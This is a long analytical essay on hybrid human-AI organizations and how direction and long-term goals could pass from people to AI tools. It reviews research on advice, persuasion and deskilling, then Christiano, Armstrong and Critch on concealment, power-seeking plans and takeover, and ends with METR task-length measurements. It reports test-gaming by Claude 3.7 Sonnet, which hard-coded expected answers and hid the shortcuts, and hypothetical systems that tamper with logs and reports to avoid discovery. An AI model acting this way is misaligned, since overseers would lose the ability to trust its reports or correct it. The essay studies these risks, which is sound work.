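Even a stubborn organization acts more slowly than a single AI agent with the same goal. A ministry that takes six weeks to compare plans gives courts, journalists and rivals that long to react. Its directors can also give close attention to only a few projects at a time, a limit that an autonomous system doesn't share. These differences shrink whenever a tool takes over an approval that a person used to give.

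Organizations also leave written plans, as Drexler points out, whereas a single agent might keep most of its plan inside its own computation. This difference should remain even if tools replace much of the staff, because tools also have to send each other instructions. But there may be far too much text for anyone to read, and it can contain hidden information, as it did in the loan experiments on MONA.

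Staff can refuse or leave, which is probably the most important difference and the easiest to lose. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the operation over years, and any of them could have objected, resigned or talked to a reporter. The worm had no purpose of its own. With very capable tools, leaders could run such an operation with far fewer people. Developers may train a tool to refuse improper orders, but leaders who control the tool could retrain it or buy another, which is much easier than replacing a department that has quit.

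Turnover has a similar effect over a longer time. Ministers lose elections, directors retire, and newcomers ask why the agency does things a certain way. A single AI agent could keep the same goal for as long as it runs. When tools replace staff, fewer newcomers arrive to ask such questions. Institutions replace AI models too, often after a year or less, but they can give each new model the old instructions and records. Leaders still get replaced when there are fewer staff, unless they use the tools to stay in power.

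Organizations are also subject to law. They have bank accounts, licences and officers whom a court can summon. List holds that members are responsible for what a group agent does only if they played certain roles, such as carrying out the act knowingly, authorizing it, or designing the organization. When tools replace staff, fewer people carry out the acts, so more of the responsibility has to fall on the people who authorize those acts or design the organization.

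Even when an organization employs many people, it can cause serious harm without anyone being held adequately responsible. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List proposes also holding the organization itself responsible, for instance through its assets or its permission to operate. A court can do this however few people work there, but only if it can enforce its orders against an organization that may have better lawyers and AI than the court.

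Replacing enough staff with AI tools removes most of these differences. List observes that AI systems, once running, don't need human participation in the way that groups do. An agency whose dozen leaders approve whatever a large collection of tools proposes would still legally be an organization, but in practice it would be close to a single AI agent.

### When the answer is yes

A hybrid organization is an ambitious agent if it has a large, long-term goal and the means to pursue it, and if one valuation guides most of its decisions for years. A health agency under a strong director could meet all three conditions. A ministry whose divisions keep undoing each other's work has the means and perhaps the stated goal, but no common valuation. A university whose scientists use AI tools for separate one-year projects may be a group agent in other respects, but the projects don't add up to an ambitious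 goal.

An organization that keeps its long-term goal out of its software is still an ambitious agent. But people can read the goal, argue about it and remove those who hold it, which nobody can reliably do with a goal hidden in a trained model. How much this helps depends on how many people still have a real part in the decisions.

An ambitious organization isn't necessarily *misaligned*. A misaligned organization pursues a goal that the people it should serve wouldn't want, or pursues a good goal by means they would reject. The health agency needs money, laboratories and influence to prepare for a pandemic, but it can ask parliament for them, explain why, and accept a refusal. If its valuation counts breaking the law or spying on citizens as a heavy loss, its tools will give low ratings to plans that involve either. But a harm that the valuation omits counts as zero, and better tools will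 find more plans that exploit the omission.

List also distinguishes an intentional agent, which pursues goals, from a moral agent, which can also reason about what it ought to do. He remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a purely self-interested agent better than any human does. A firm can therefore fall short as a moral agent even when it is full of decent people, and a firm with few people left would depend even more on what its leaders wrote into the valuation. An agency can serve its director well while serving the public badly, so whether the leaders chose an acceptable goal is a separate question.

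## Do people still choose the direction when AI frames the options?

The health agency's director may decide very little of what the agency does, even if she writes the ten-year goal, sets the valuation and signs every order. If all she knows about a proposal is what her AI adviser reports, her approval adds almost nothing to its recommendation. Direction can pass to the tools in this way even if none of them has a goal.

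### The right to decide and the power to decide

The same thing happens among people. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose.

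In the model, a leader and an adviser each study a set of possible projects. The leader has probability E of learning what the projects would bring, and the adviser has probability e. An informed leader picks the project she prefers. If only the adviser is informed, she approves his recommendation rather than pick a project herself, because some of the projects would do serious harm and she can't tell which. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The adviser's recommendation therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e.

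| Situation | E | e | Leader decides | Adviser's recommendation decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy leader, weak adviser | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Busy leader, strong adviser | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Leader who has lost some skill | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Well-informed leader | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Approving a proposal without understanding it can be sensible. Suppose the director's best project is worth 100 points to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth 80 on average. If the adviser is informed half the time, she can expect 40 points without studying anything, so becoming informed herself adds 60. If the adviser is informed 90% of the time, she can expect 72 points, and her own study adds only 28. She therefore has less reason to study the options when her adviser is better informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, leaders also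 study less when they have too many projects to supervise or too little time to decide. AI tools that can draft dozens of proposals in a few days give leaders more to review and less time for each decision.

In the model, people who direct AI have one advantage over leaders with human advisers. A human adviser who expects the leader to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a leader sometimes gains by interfering less. Overruling a tool with no aims of its own doesn't make it search less thoroughly, so the director can overrule it as often as she has time to.

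### An adviser that wants nothing

Aghion and Tirole's adviser steers toward projects that benefit him, such as ones that help his career. An AI tool without aims has no such interests, but *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that its real authority can still do harm, because an AI agent with no ambition is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and its data.

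An AI model can also steer an agency's decisions without anyone intending it. Suppose training left the agency's planning model with a slight preference for large plants. Out of 50 close decisions between one large plant and several small ones, the model's recommendation settles 36, all in favor of the large plant. The agency now has a policy of building large plants, though no person chose that policy. Human advisers have preferences too, but theirs vary, whereas an agency may use copies of one model, with the same preference, in every department.

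Language models show such a regularity when they order stock. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave models a standard problem in which a seller must order goods before knowing demand. The models reproduced a well-known human pattern of ordering too much in some situations and too little in others, and they adjusted their orders toward recent demand more than people do. A health agency that took such advice on vaccines might stock up after every bad winter and run down its reserves after every mild one.

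### Can people tell good advice from bad?

A leader could avoid this if she approved the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones. Psychologists have studied how people fail to do so since at least the 1990s, when experiments in simulated cockpits showed pilots acting on faulty automated warnings. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, from *under-reliance*, which is rejecting right advice.

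People sometimes reject correct AI advice and sometimes follow wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they finished with the correct answer at most 64% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the advice. Richer displays of the advice didn't help them tell correct advice from wrong advice. In one condition, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice.

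Earlier research is consistent with this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, especially when the AI was stronger. In a 2024 clinical trial, access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

These results complicate one of Aghion and Tirole's suggested measures of real authority, how often leaders overrule their advisers. A director who is only slightly more likely to reject a bad proposal than a good one is mostly adding noise to a direction that the adviser sets, even if she rejects 30% of proposals and so looks firmly in charge. Aghion and Tirole also warn that advisers may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. Similarly, a planning model trained on the director's approvals will stop producing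 what she rejects, so she will overrule it less often whether or not its advice has improved.

### Which options reach the list

The director can't choose an option she never sees. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and, when it did, its average rank was 1.23. This alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. Their salary test is stronger evidence. Giving a job an AI-related title, with all other details unchanged, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, but in matched US records AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. If the same leaning affects advice to organizations, which these experiments didn't test, AI advisers would tend to recommend handing more work to AI, even if they had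 no goal of gaining influence.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made models choose between two responses to common business tensions and found a similar uniformity in their strategic choices. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, and the answers usually clustered around the same strategy whatever the company's circumstances. Rewording the question often didn't change this. One of the favoured answers was to put the long term ahead of the short term. A tool trained only on short tasks could therefore still push an organization toward longer plans than its leaders would have chosen, because such plans sound good in the text it learned from.

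The developer's training choices can also affect which option a model favours. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, wrote 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is legal but rising. He compared a small Llama model before and after its developer, Meta, had trained it to follow instructions and certain values. The untrained version favoured the more cautious or ethical option in 10 dilemmas and the trained version in 19. Park then added a reason to choose the other option, such as a looming bankruptcy. When a model had first favoured the cautious or ethical option, the untrained version switched in 67% of cases and the trained version in 9%. GPT-5 mini switched in 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%.

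Many people would be glad that an AI won't give way on contaminated food, but Park is concerned that the organization using the model didn't make that choice and can't easily change it with better instructions. The training also changed whose interests the Llama models put first. When Park asked them to rank the groups affected by a decision, shareholders came top in 69% of the untrained version's answers and 28% of the trained version's, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. These were small models answering very simple questions, so larger ones with a full briefing may adapt better.

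A leader can test whether an AI offers the same options regardless of the situation by changing a fact that should change the answer. If the health agency asks for a vaccine plan for an island of 50,000 people and another for a country of 50 million, and both plans centre on one large plant, the AI isn't fitting its advice to the situation.

### How the forecast is worded

Even when the list of options is fair, its wording can decide which one people choose. If a plan protects 7,600 of a country's 8,000 care homes, a briefing writer can accurately say that it protects 95% of them or that it leaves 400 exposed. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that such differences in wording change what people choose.

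Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, measured how far AI can move opinions when it tries. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

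The advantage seems to come from volume. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether people felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

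When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. But a director who signs a four-year contract the same afternoon commits before the effect can fade. However, the researchers told these systems to persuade, and the participants were answering a survey with nothing at stake. AI also had a smaller advantage over human persuaders with people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points rather than 7.0). An AI adviser told only to forecast may have much less influence on an expert, although training on users' approval could teach it some of the same persuasive habits.

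The director could ask for each forecast in both wordings, with the numbers before the argument. She could also limit briefings to a page and have someone check a few claims at random. Leaders have a reason to take all of these steps if they notice that they agree most readily with the longest briefings.

### What the summary leaves out

Park lists summaries among the ways AI shapes what reaches decision-makers, but his experiments don't test them, and the evidence is thinner here than for the other channels. Aghion and Tirole's model still implies a danger. Suppose a 400-page inspection report mentions on page 212 that the laboratory tested the air filters only when they were dry. The summary gives the filters' excellent results but omits this detail. The director believes that she is informed and that the decision is her own. Her E in the model is still low, but neither she nor anyone counting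 her decisions can tell.

She can't find an omission by reading the summary more carefully, so her staff could read a few source documents in full each month and list what the summaries missed. She could also track where bad news comes from. If she keeps learning about problems from nurses or journalists and then finds them in reports her tools had already summarised, the summaries are leaving out something she needs.

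### Losing the skill to judge

All of these checks need people who can recognise a bad plan. People can lose this ability through disuse, which is called *deskilling*. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable, but together these decisions weaken the skill.

The best-known field evidence is a 2025 study of 19 experienced specialists who look for growths in the bowel, reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate, and that other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. The study is a reason for concern but far from proof that AI assistance caused the decline.

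*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a more controlled test with logic puzzles. Making AI help cheaper led people to use it more, and those who asked for it did worse once the researchers took it away. People who started out weaker may have asked more often, which would explain part of the gap. Later skill depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much reasoning they still did themselves. AI can still improve the work while people have it. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better on data science tasks than those without.

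*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, government officials are less able to renegotiate the delegation or take it back. To detect lost skill, the health agency could have its planners do one real task without AI each quarter and compare the results over the years. This would reveal a decline among experienced staff, but it would miss recruits who never learned the skill. It also works better for choosing sample sizes than for ten-year strategy, where nobody can check the answer.

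### When AI gives leaders more control

Leaders depended on other people's framing long before AI. A health minister chooses from options written by officials, who have their own careers and favourite projects. AI could make leaders less dependent on them. If a director can question a tool about twenty reports in an evening instead of reading two, her E might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the share of decisions the adviser makes would fall from 72% to 36%. This happens only if she learns enough to reject a proposal for a reason the adviser didn't give her.

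A better-informed leader can also become harder for others to control. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can take a hard problem to the board or privately to an AI. Asking the board for help suggests that she isn't very able and raises her risk of dismissal, so she prefers the AI and tells the board less. In the model, shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board that monitors her less, because otherwise she would stop sharing information. Giving the board its own AI partly offsets this effect, but reverses it only if the AI improves the directors' skills considerably more than hers. The argument is mathematical and uses no data from real boards, but it suggests that a parliament overseeing the health agency would need better tools than the director has.

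### Forming a view first

The simplest remedy is for the director to write down her choice and her reasons before she sees the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. If the agency's staff expect 10,000 infections and the AI forecasts 16,000, the agency can average the two forecasts and plan for 13,000. The director can't average converting two breweries and building one large plant, but if she and the AI disagree, she at least knows which decision to examine more closely. In the puzzle experiment, people who kept reasoning for themselves kept more of their skill, which is another reason to work this way.

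A second AI adviser is less independent than it seems. All 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' study overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than those for comparable non-AI jobs, and Romasanta and colleagues' seven models mostly gave the same strategic advice. Switching to another developer's model may therefore not remove a shared leaning. When several AIs agree, a person can also find it harder to disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines this pressure in an experiment with 50 prediction tasks. A regional doctor who has seen the care homes may be a better second adviser than another model trained on much the same text.

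Forming a view takes time, and the director may manage it for only 10 decisions out of 50, so which 10 she picks matters a great deal. If she works out for herself what the valuation should count, where the large budgets go and which projects to stop, she could still set the agency's direction while her adviser settles most of the rest. But she has to find those decisions without relying on the adviser to point them out.

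## By what routes could long-term goals move from the people into the tools?

A health agency director who works out 10 decisions herself and leaves 40 to her AI adviser still holds the agency's long-term goal, provided her tools have no long-term goals of their own. Tools could acquire such goals by several routes. Some begin when people hand over work to save time or beat a rival. Others begin in training, where a tool could pick up a goal that nobody asked for.

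### Approval takes most of the time

Suppose an AI system takes 10 minutes to prepare an order for medical supplies and an official takes 50 minutes to check it, so each order takes an hour. If the agency makes the system ten times faster, an order still takes 51 minutes. If the official then checks only one order in ten, the average time per order falls to 6 minutes, with 1 minute for the AI and 5 for the official. After the speedup, the agency can save much more time only by checking less.

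The writer Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slower steps come to take up most of the time. In automated share trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can never make the firm more than twice as fast. Staffing adds to the pressure, because the agency's system can prepare an order every minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day, and checking them all would take 50 officials.

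The people who remain may also contribute less. Gwern describes this change in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Much of the agency's work is held up by things other than human checks, though. If a steel tank takes three weeks to arrive, skipping a 50-minute check saves almost no time. Officials can also approve a rule in advance, such as one that allows any order under £10,000 from a listed supplier, and spend their time on the exceptions. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

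When the agency checks fewer orders, it hands more decisions to the system, but each unchecked order is still a bounded task. The larger risk is that once nobody reads the orders, the agency has to judge the system by its results, which can change what the system learns to aim at.

### Tools that learn by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

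Being able to act also helps a system learn. Suppose the agency wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible vaccine doses that works, and each trial gives a clear yes or no. A system that picks each dose after seeing the last result can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs 10 trials. A system that has to use trials somebody else chose in advance may need nearly all 1,000.

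Gwern finds similar advantages throughout AI design. Systems do better when they can choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard problem and which examples to learn from. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions those games didn't contain.

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that, outside games, the most exciting advances had come from training on data rather than from reinforcement learning. A later version of this argument is that, although people will build agents, a very large prediction model will do most of the thinking, with a light addition that makes it useful as a chatbot or an agent. On this account, 99.9% of the computation used to build GPT-3.5 went into the prediction model. The share is probably lower for newer models trained with much more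 reinforcement learning.

But a small addition may be enough to turn a predictor into an agent, as with Bengio's Predictor. Gwern's argument also has a gap, because he gives good reasons to expect tools that act within a task but much weaker reasons to expect goals that outlast it. For example, choosing which dose to test next is an action, but it serves the present task and doesn't require the tool to consider the next ten years.

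### Plans that give the planner more power

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could recommend being given more authority without wanting it. Suppose the director asks for the best way to prepare for a pandemic using only what the agency already has. That includes money, staff, laboratories and the AI system itself. If the system is faster and cleverer than the staff, the best plan may be to put it in charge. A plan that had the staff consult the system constantly and always follow its advice would have much the same effect, without openly saying so.

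One critic replied that a tool does nothing by default, so people can tell it to do a limited job and stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" will stop, but its plan may still create an agent. Another critic objected that Armstrong hadn't specified any design or said when a tool becomes an agent. This is a fair criticism of a very short essay, which shows that such a plan could rank highest but not how often it would.

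The director also has a simple defence, since people have to carry out the plan. She can ask only for plans in which staff approve every purchase, or reject any plan that gives the system new powers. This is harder if the agency grants the powers one at a time. It might let the system reorder masks, then switch suppliers, then move money between budgets. One of Armstrong's readers asked how anyone would stop people making a tool more of an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time.

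Some evidence suggests that AI advice favours AI. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models overestimate salaries for AI jobs. They also asked models to estimate how many degrees and other credentials various programmes had awarded, and the models overestimated the figures for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar computing programmes. But this is a bias toward AI as a subject, which is very different from a tool recommending more power for itself.

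People may not follow the advice either, even when they think highly of the adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or got no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. AI did raise donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but the researchers had told it to persuade people.

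### Training that teaches a system not to get caught

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, described how training could make a tool's goal longer-term even if everyone wanted it to stay short-term. His comments were part of the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay.

Suppose the health agency asks an AI system to improve the software that hospitals use to report shortages. The agency could give process-based feedback by reading the code, asking the system to explain it, and judging it without running it. It could also give outcome-based feedback by running the code for a week and counting the reported shortages. Christiano expects competition to push firms toward outcome-based feedback. Running an engineer's code is a very useful way to evaluate it, especially when the engineer is too skilled for others to judge the work by reading it.

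The count can fall because hospitals get their supplies sooner, or because the new software makes shortages harder to report. Training on the count rewards both. Christiano expects small versions of this problem but thinks they won't matter much. He worries about systems skilled enough to alter logs, fake users' reports and interfere with any other checks people try.

AI systems have already gamed their tests in simpler ways. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Users said it also hid these shortcuts in other files, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These reports are evidence of cheating on short tasks, but not of a long-term goal.

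Christiano's next step is what could produce one. Three months after the new software arrives, a nurse tells an inspector that it no longer accepts her reports. The agency labels the episode as bad behaviour and trains the system on it. The system could learn either of two lessons:

- Don't interfere with the reports.
- Don't interfere with the reports in any way that people will discover later.

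A system that learns to avoid failure and one that learns to avoid discovery both escape the penalty, but the second has to care about what nurses and inspectors will find out months from now. The agency wanted a tool for a one-week task but has given it a long-term goal. The system doesn't need to be especially good at long-term planning, because it can use short-term skills, such as editing a log, to keep people from finding out. If the agency trains away every failure it can detect and correct, the only failures left may eventually be ones it can't detect or can't correct.

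Christiano compares this to *overfitting*, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. It can also happen without any training on the later discoveries. He imagines that 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The short-term systems all distort this week's measurements, so people eventually catch and discard them. If each inspection removed 90% of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones (invented figures), the long-term share would rise from 5% to 34% after one inspection and 84% after two. Honest systems would also survive, so the danger depends on how rare they are, which people can't learn from the inspections.

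Christiano's "wild guess" was that tampering with measurements had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. His estimate of the chance that AI takes over the world was lower, at 10–20%, depending on the definition.

### Would firms fix the problem?

Edelman mainly objected that firms would have to ignore the danger. He compared a misbehaving AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, both of which put the employer at risk. Nearly all the harm from carbon emissions, by contrast, falls on other people. Even a superhuman system would find it very hard to hide every trace of tampering. Edelman therefore expected some of the damage to show, and firms to act once it hurt their profits.

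Another participant thought firms would act, but would choose the cheapest fix. If punishing an AI for accounting fraud makes the visible fraud stop, the firm has little reason to ask whether the system has become honest or has just learned to hide the fraud. The participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each treatment solves an immediate problem but resistance builds up.

Christiano agreed that tampering would probably cost firms money. But if a fault is common enough to affect profits, developers can often train a capable model out of it quickly, and that training could teach the model concealment. He thought that firms would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed, and that experiments could probably show whether models really refrain from tampering or would still take a decisive opportunity to seize control.

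Edelman's reply is most convincing when the firm itself suffers the damage, and weaker for a public body. A missing shortage report harms a patient but makes the health agency's published figures look better, so the agency may have little reason to investigate.

The agency can also avoid some of these steps. Barak suggested keeping training separate from use, so that the system has no stake in what happens to the code it writes on the job. He compared such a system to a consultant who arrives for one project with thousands of years of experience. MONA avoids a different step, because the overseer scores each action before anyone knows the result. Both methods forgo information that a rival could use to improve its own system.

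In Christiano's other mechanism, a system acquires a hidden long-term goal by accident and keeps it because the system scores well. Carlsmith's protocol-writing system illustrates this. Christiano adds that very few short-term goals, mainly the goal of scoring well, lead to equally high scores. He gave a 25% chance that this both becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

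Edelman found this plausible but speculative. Training may favour a short-term system, which aims only at the task and can learn from its scores across many tasks, because a system with a long-term goal has to work out how to score well during each one. He added that the accident would have to happen extremely consistently to leave people without powerful short-term AI. Christiano replied that even occasional accidents matter. If the agency discards every system that games its scores, a system with a hidden goal may look like the best one left.

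### Tasks that last for years

Developers may also ask for long-term work directly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that longer tasks require AI to take more initiative, and that training for effectiveness tends to make it more driven. They note that labs are building agents because users want them and investors are excited.

The argument for this starts from the obstacles that long projects run into. During a four-year factory project, a supplier may go bankrupt, the site may flood and a new minister may change the rules. To finish the factory anyway, a system must keep finding new ways to reach the same goal instead of switching goals after each setback. A system that does this behaves as if it wants the goal, whatever is happening inside it. The ability to do long tasks would then be nearly the same as the tendency to want things.

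The target may differ from the one the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them desires for things such as food and friendship, and many now use birth control. If an AI system's target differs from the agency's in a similar way, the system could treat an official who tries to cancel the factory as just another obstacle.

Critics answer that this uses "want" too broadly. Someone can ask a language model how to build a factory and then how to close one, and it will find ways around the obstacles both times. A target that people can change with a sentence is much less dangerous than one the system tries to keep. A method like MONA might also produce a system that works on the four-year project but aims only at its next good rating.

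Supporters of the argument reply that nobody can write a whole plan in advance. Even 20 uncertain events with two outcomes each would require more than a million versions of the plan. Something has to revise the plan as events unfold, and calling it a tool doesn't make it safe. But the agency's leaders could revise the plan themselves, asking a tool for options after each setback. Something has to keep pursuing the target, but it could be the organization rather than the software.

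Carlsmith points to an incentive that is harder to avoid. People care about long-term results, which gives companies a reason to train AI on year-long projects. Even in training for harmlessness, where conversations may last only minutes, developers want the model to take account of harm decades later. They want it to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't go off for ten years, and they wouldn't accept a model that completed a short task by poisoning the next century's drinking water.

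Refusing to cause harm requires less than working to prevent it. A model can refuse to help someone bomb a water supply without trying to protect it from everyone else. But developers who reward refusals might produce a model with the goal of protecting it, and both kinds of model would refuse the same requests.

Carlsmith argues that people can sometimes get long-term results from a system that optimises only for its next reward. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The AI proposes next steps, and she rewards the good ones. If she can recognise good steps she couldn't have thought of, the AI's best way to earn rewards may be to propose steps that lead toward her goal. If it can mislead her into rewarding bad plans, she gets plans that look good and fail, rather than plans for an AI takeover.

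People may not be able to judge the steps in the hardest tasks, and developers may not be able to build a system with only short-term goals. Training AI directly on long-term goals may also work better, and Carlsmith thinks people might well do it even when they don't need to.

### Competition that nobody steers

Even if every developer avoided these mistakes, competition could push people out of decisions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead along the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

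His main story begins with software that advises managers. Managers find that it can direct their staff, so they let it. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, and the automated companies start trading mostly with each other. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content with cheap goods. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

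In one of Critch's variations, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the others relax theirs. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Making each AI system safer could help, but Critch thinks people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

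Critics of Critch's argument doubt that competition is strong enough to do this if the AI really serves its owners. Suppose each company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests. By the time companies that reinvest 99% had grown 10,000-fold, a rival that reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs would have lost less than a third of its size relative to them. A few powerful governments could also force companies to slow down, and honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch replies that each loss of control may be too small to prompt action, even if every board wishes the others would stop.

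The critics are right that the story's ending is hard to explain if every tool does what its owner wants. The earlier stages are easier to believe, because a board can let human control weaken while its AI follows every instruction. The long-term direction then comes from competition rather than from any tool or person.

### Which routes need the least to go wrong

The table ranks the routes roughly from the fewest assumptions to the most.

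| Route | What must be true | Could it work without anyone intending it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work | Checking takes most of the time, and delay is costly | Yes, but it moves decisions rather than goals |
| Competition | Handing over decisions brings an advantage, and no rule or agreement restrains the rivals | Yes |
| Training for long-term results | Developers want such results, and this training works better than rewarding good next steps | Partly: developers choose the long horizon but may get a different goal |
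| Learning by acting | Systems that act learn more, and their goals outlast the task | Partly: developers intend the actions but not the lasting goals |
| Penalties for tampering discovered later | Firms reward outcomes, AI tampers, firms train on what they discover later, and the AI learns concealment instead of honesty | Yes |
| An accidental long-term goal | The goal arises in training, earns high scores and escapes detection | Yes |
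| Advice | The best plan gives the tool more power, the request allows this, and people carry it out | Yes, if people accept it in small steps |

Faster work and competition require little more than ordinary business pressures, but they can leave the tools without goals of their own. Christiano's mechanism, which works through penalties, requires several things to go wrong in a row, but it could give a tool a long-term goal even while everyone involved was trying to correct its behaviour. The routes can also combine. If the health agency stops checking nine orders in ten to keep up with a rival, it has to judge its tools mostly by their results, and Christiano's mechanism can begin.

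## How much direction have labs and firms handed over so far?

The health agency could give its AI system two-day jobs instead of two-hour ones, let it spend money and write to suppliers without asking anyone, or let it decide which problems deserve work. Only the last change hands over direction, and even then the system could choose its own work for years while having only goals that people gave it.

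AI systems do much longer tasks than they did in early 2025, and labs and firms give them more freedom to act. People still choose most of the work, at least according to the labs. Any goals the systems have of their own are the hardest to detect, and an incident in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to look for them more closely.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,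 with a horizon of 16 hours (about two working days) or more.

The trend is clearer than the individual numbers. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. When it switched to a new set of tasks in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. The switch also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

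Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that somebody depends on. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older tasks, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An official who needed the work to be right four times out of five would have had to limit it to tasks that take a person about half an hour.

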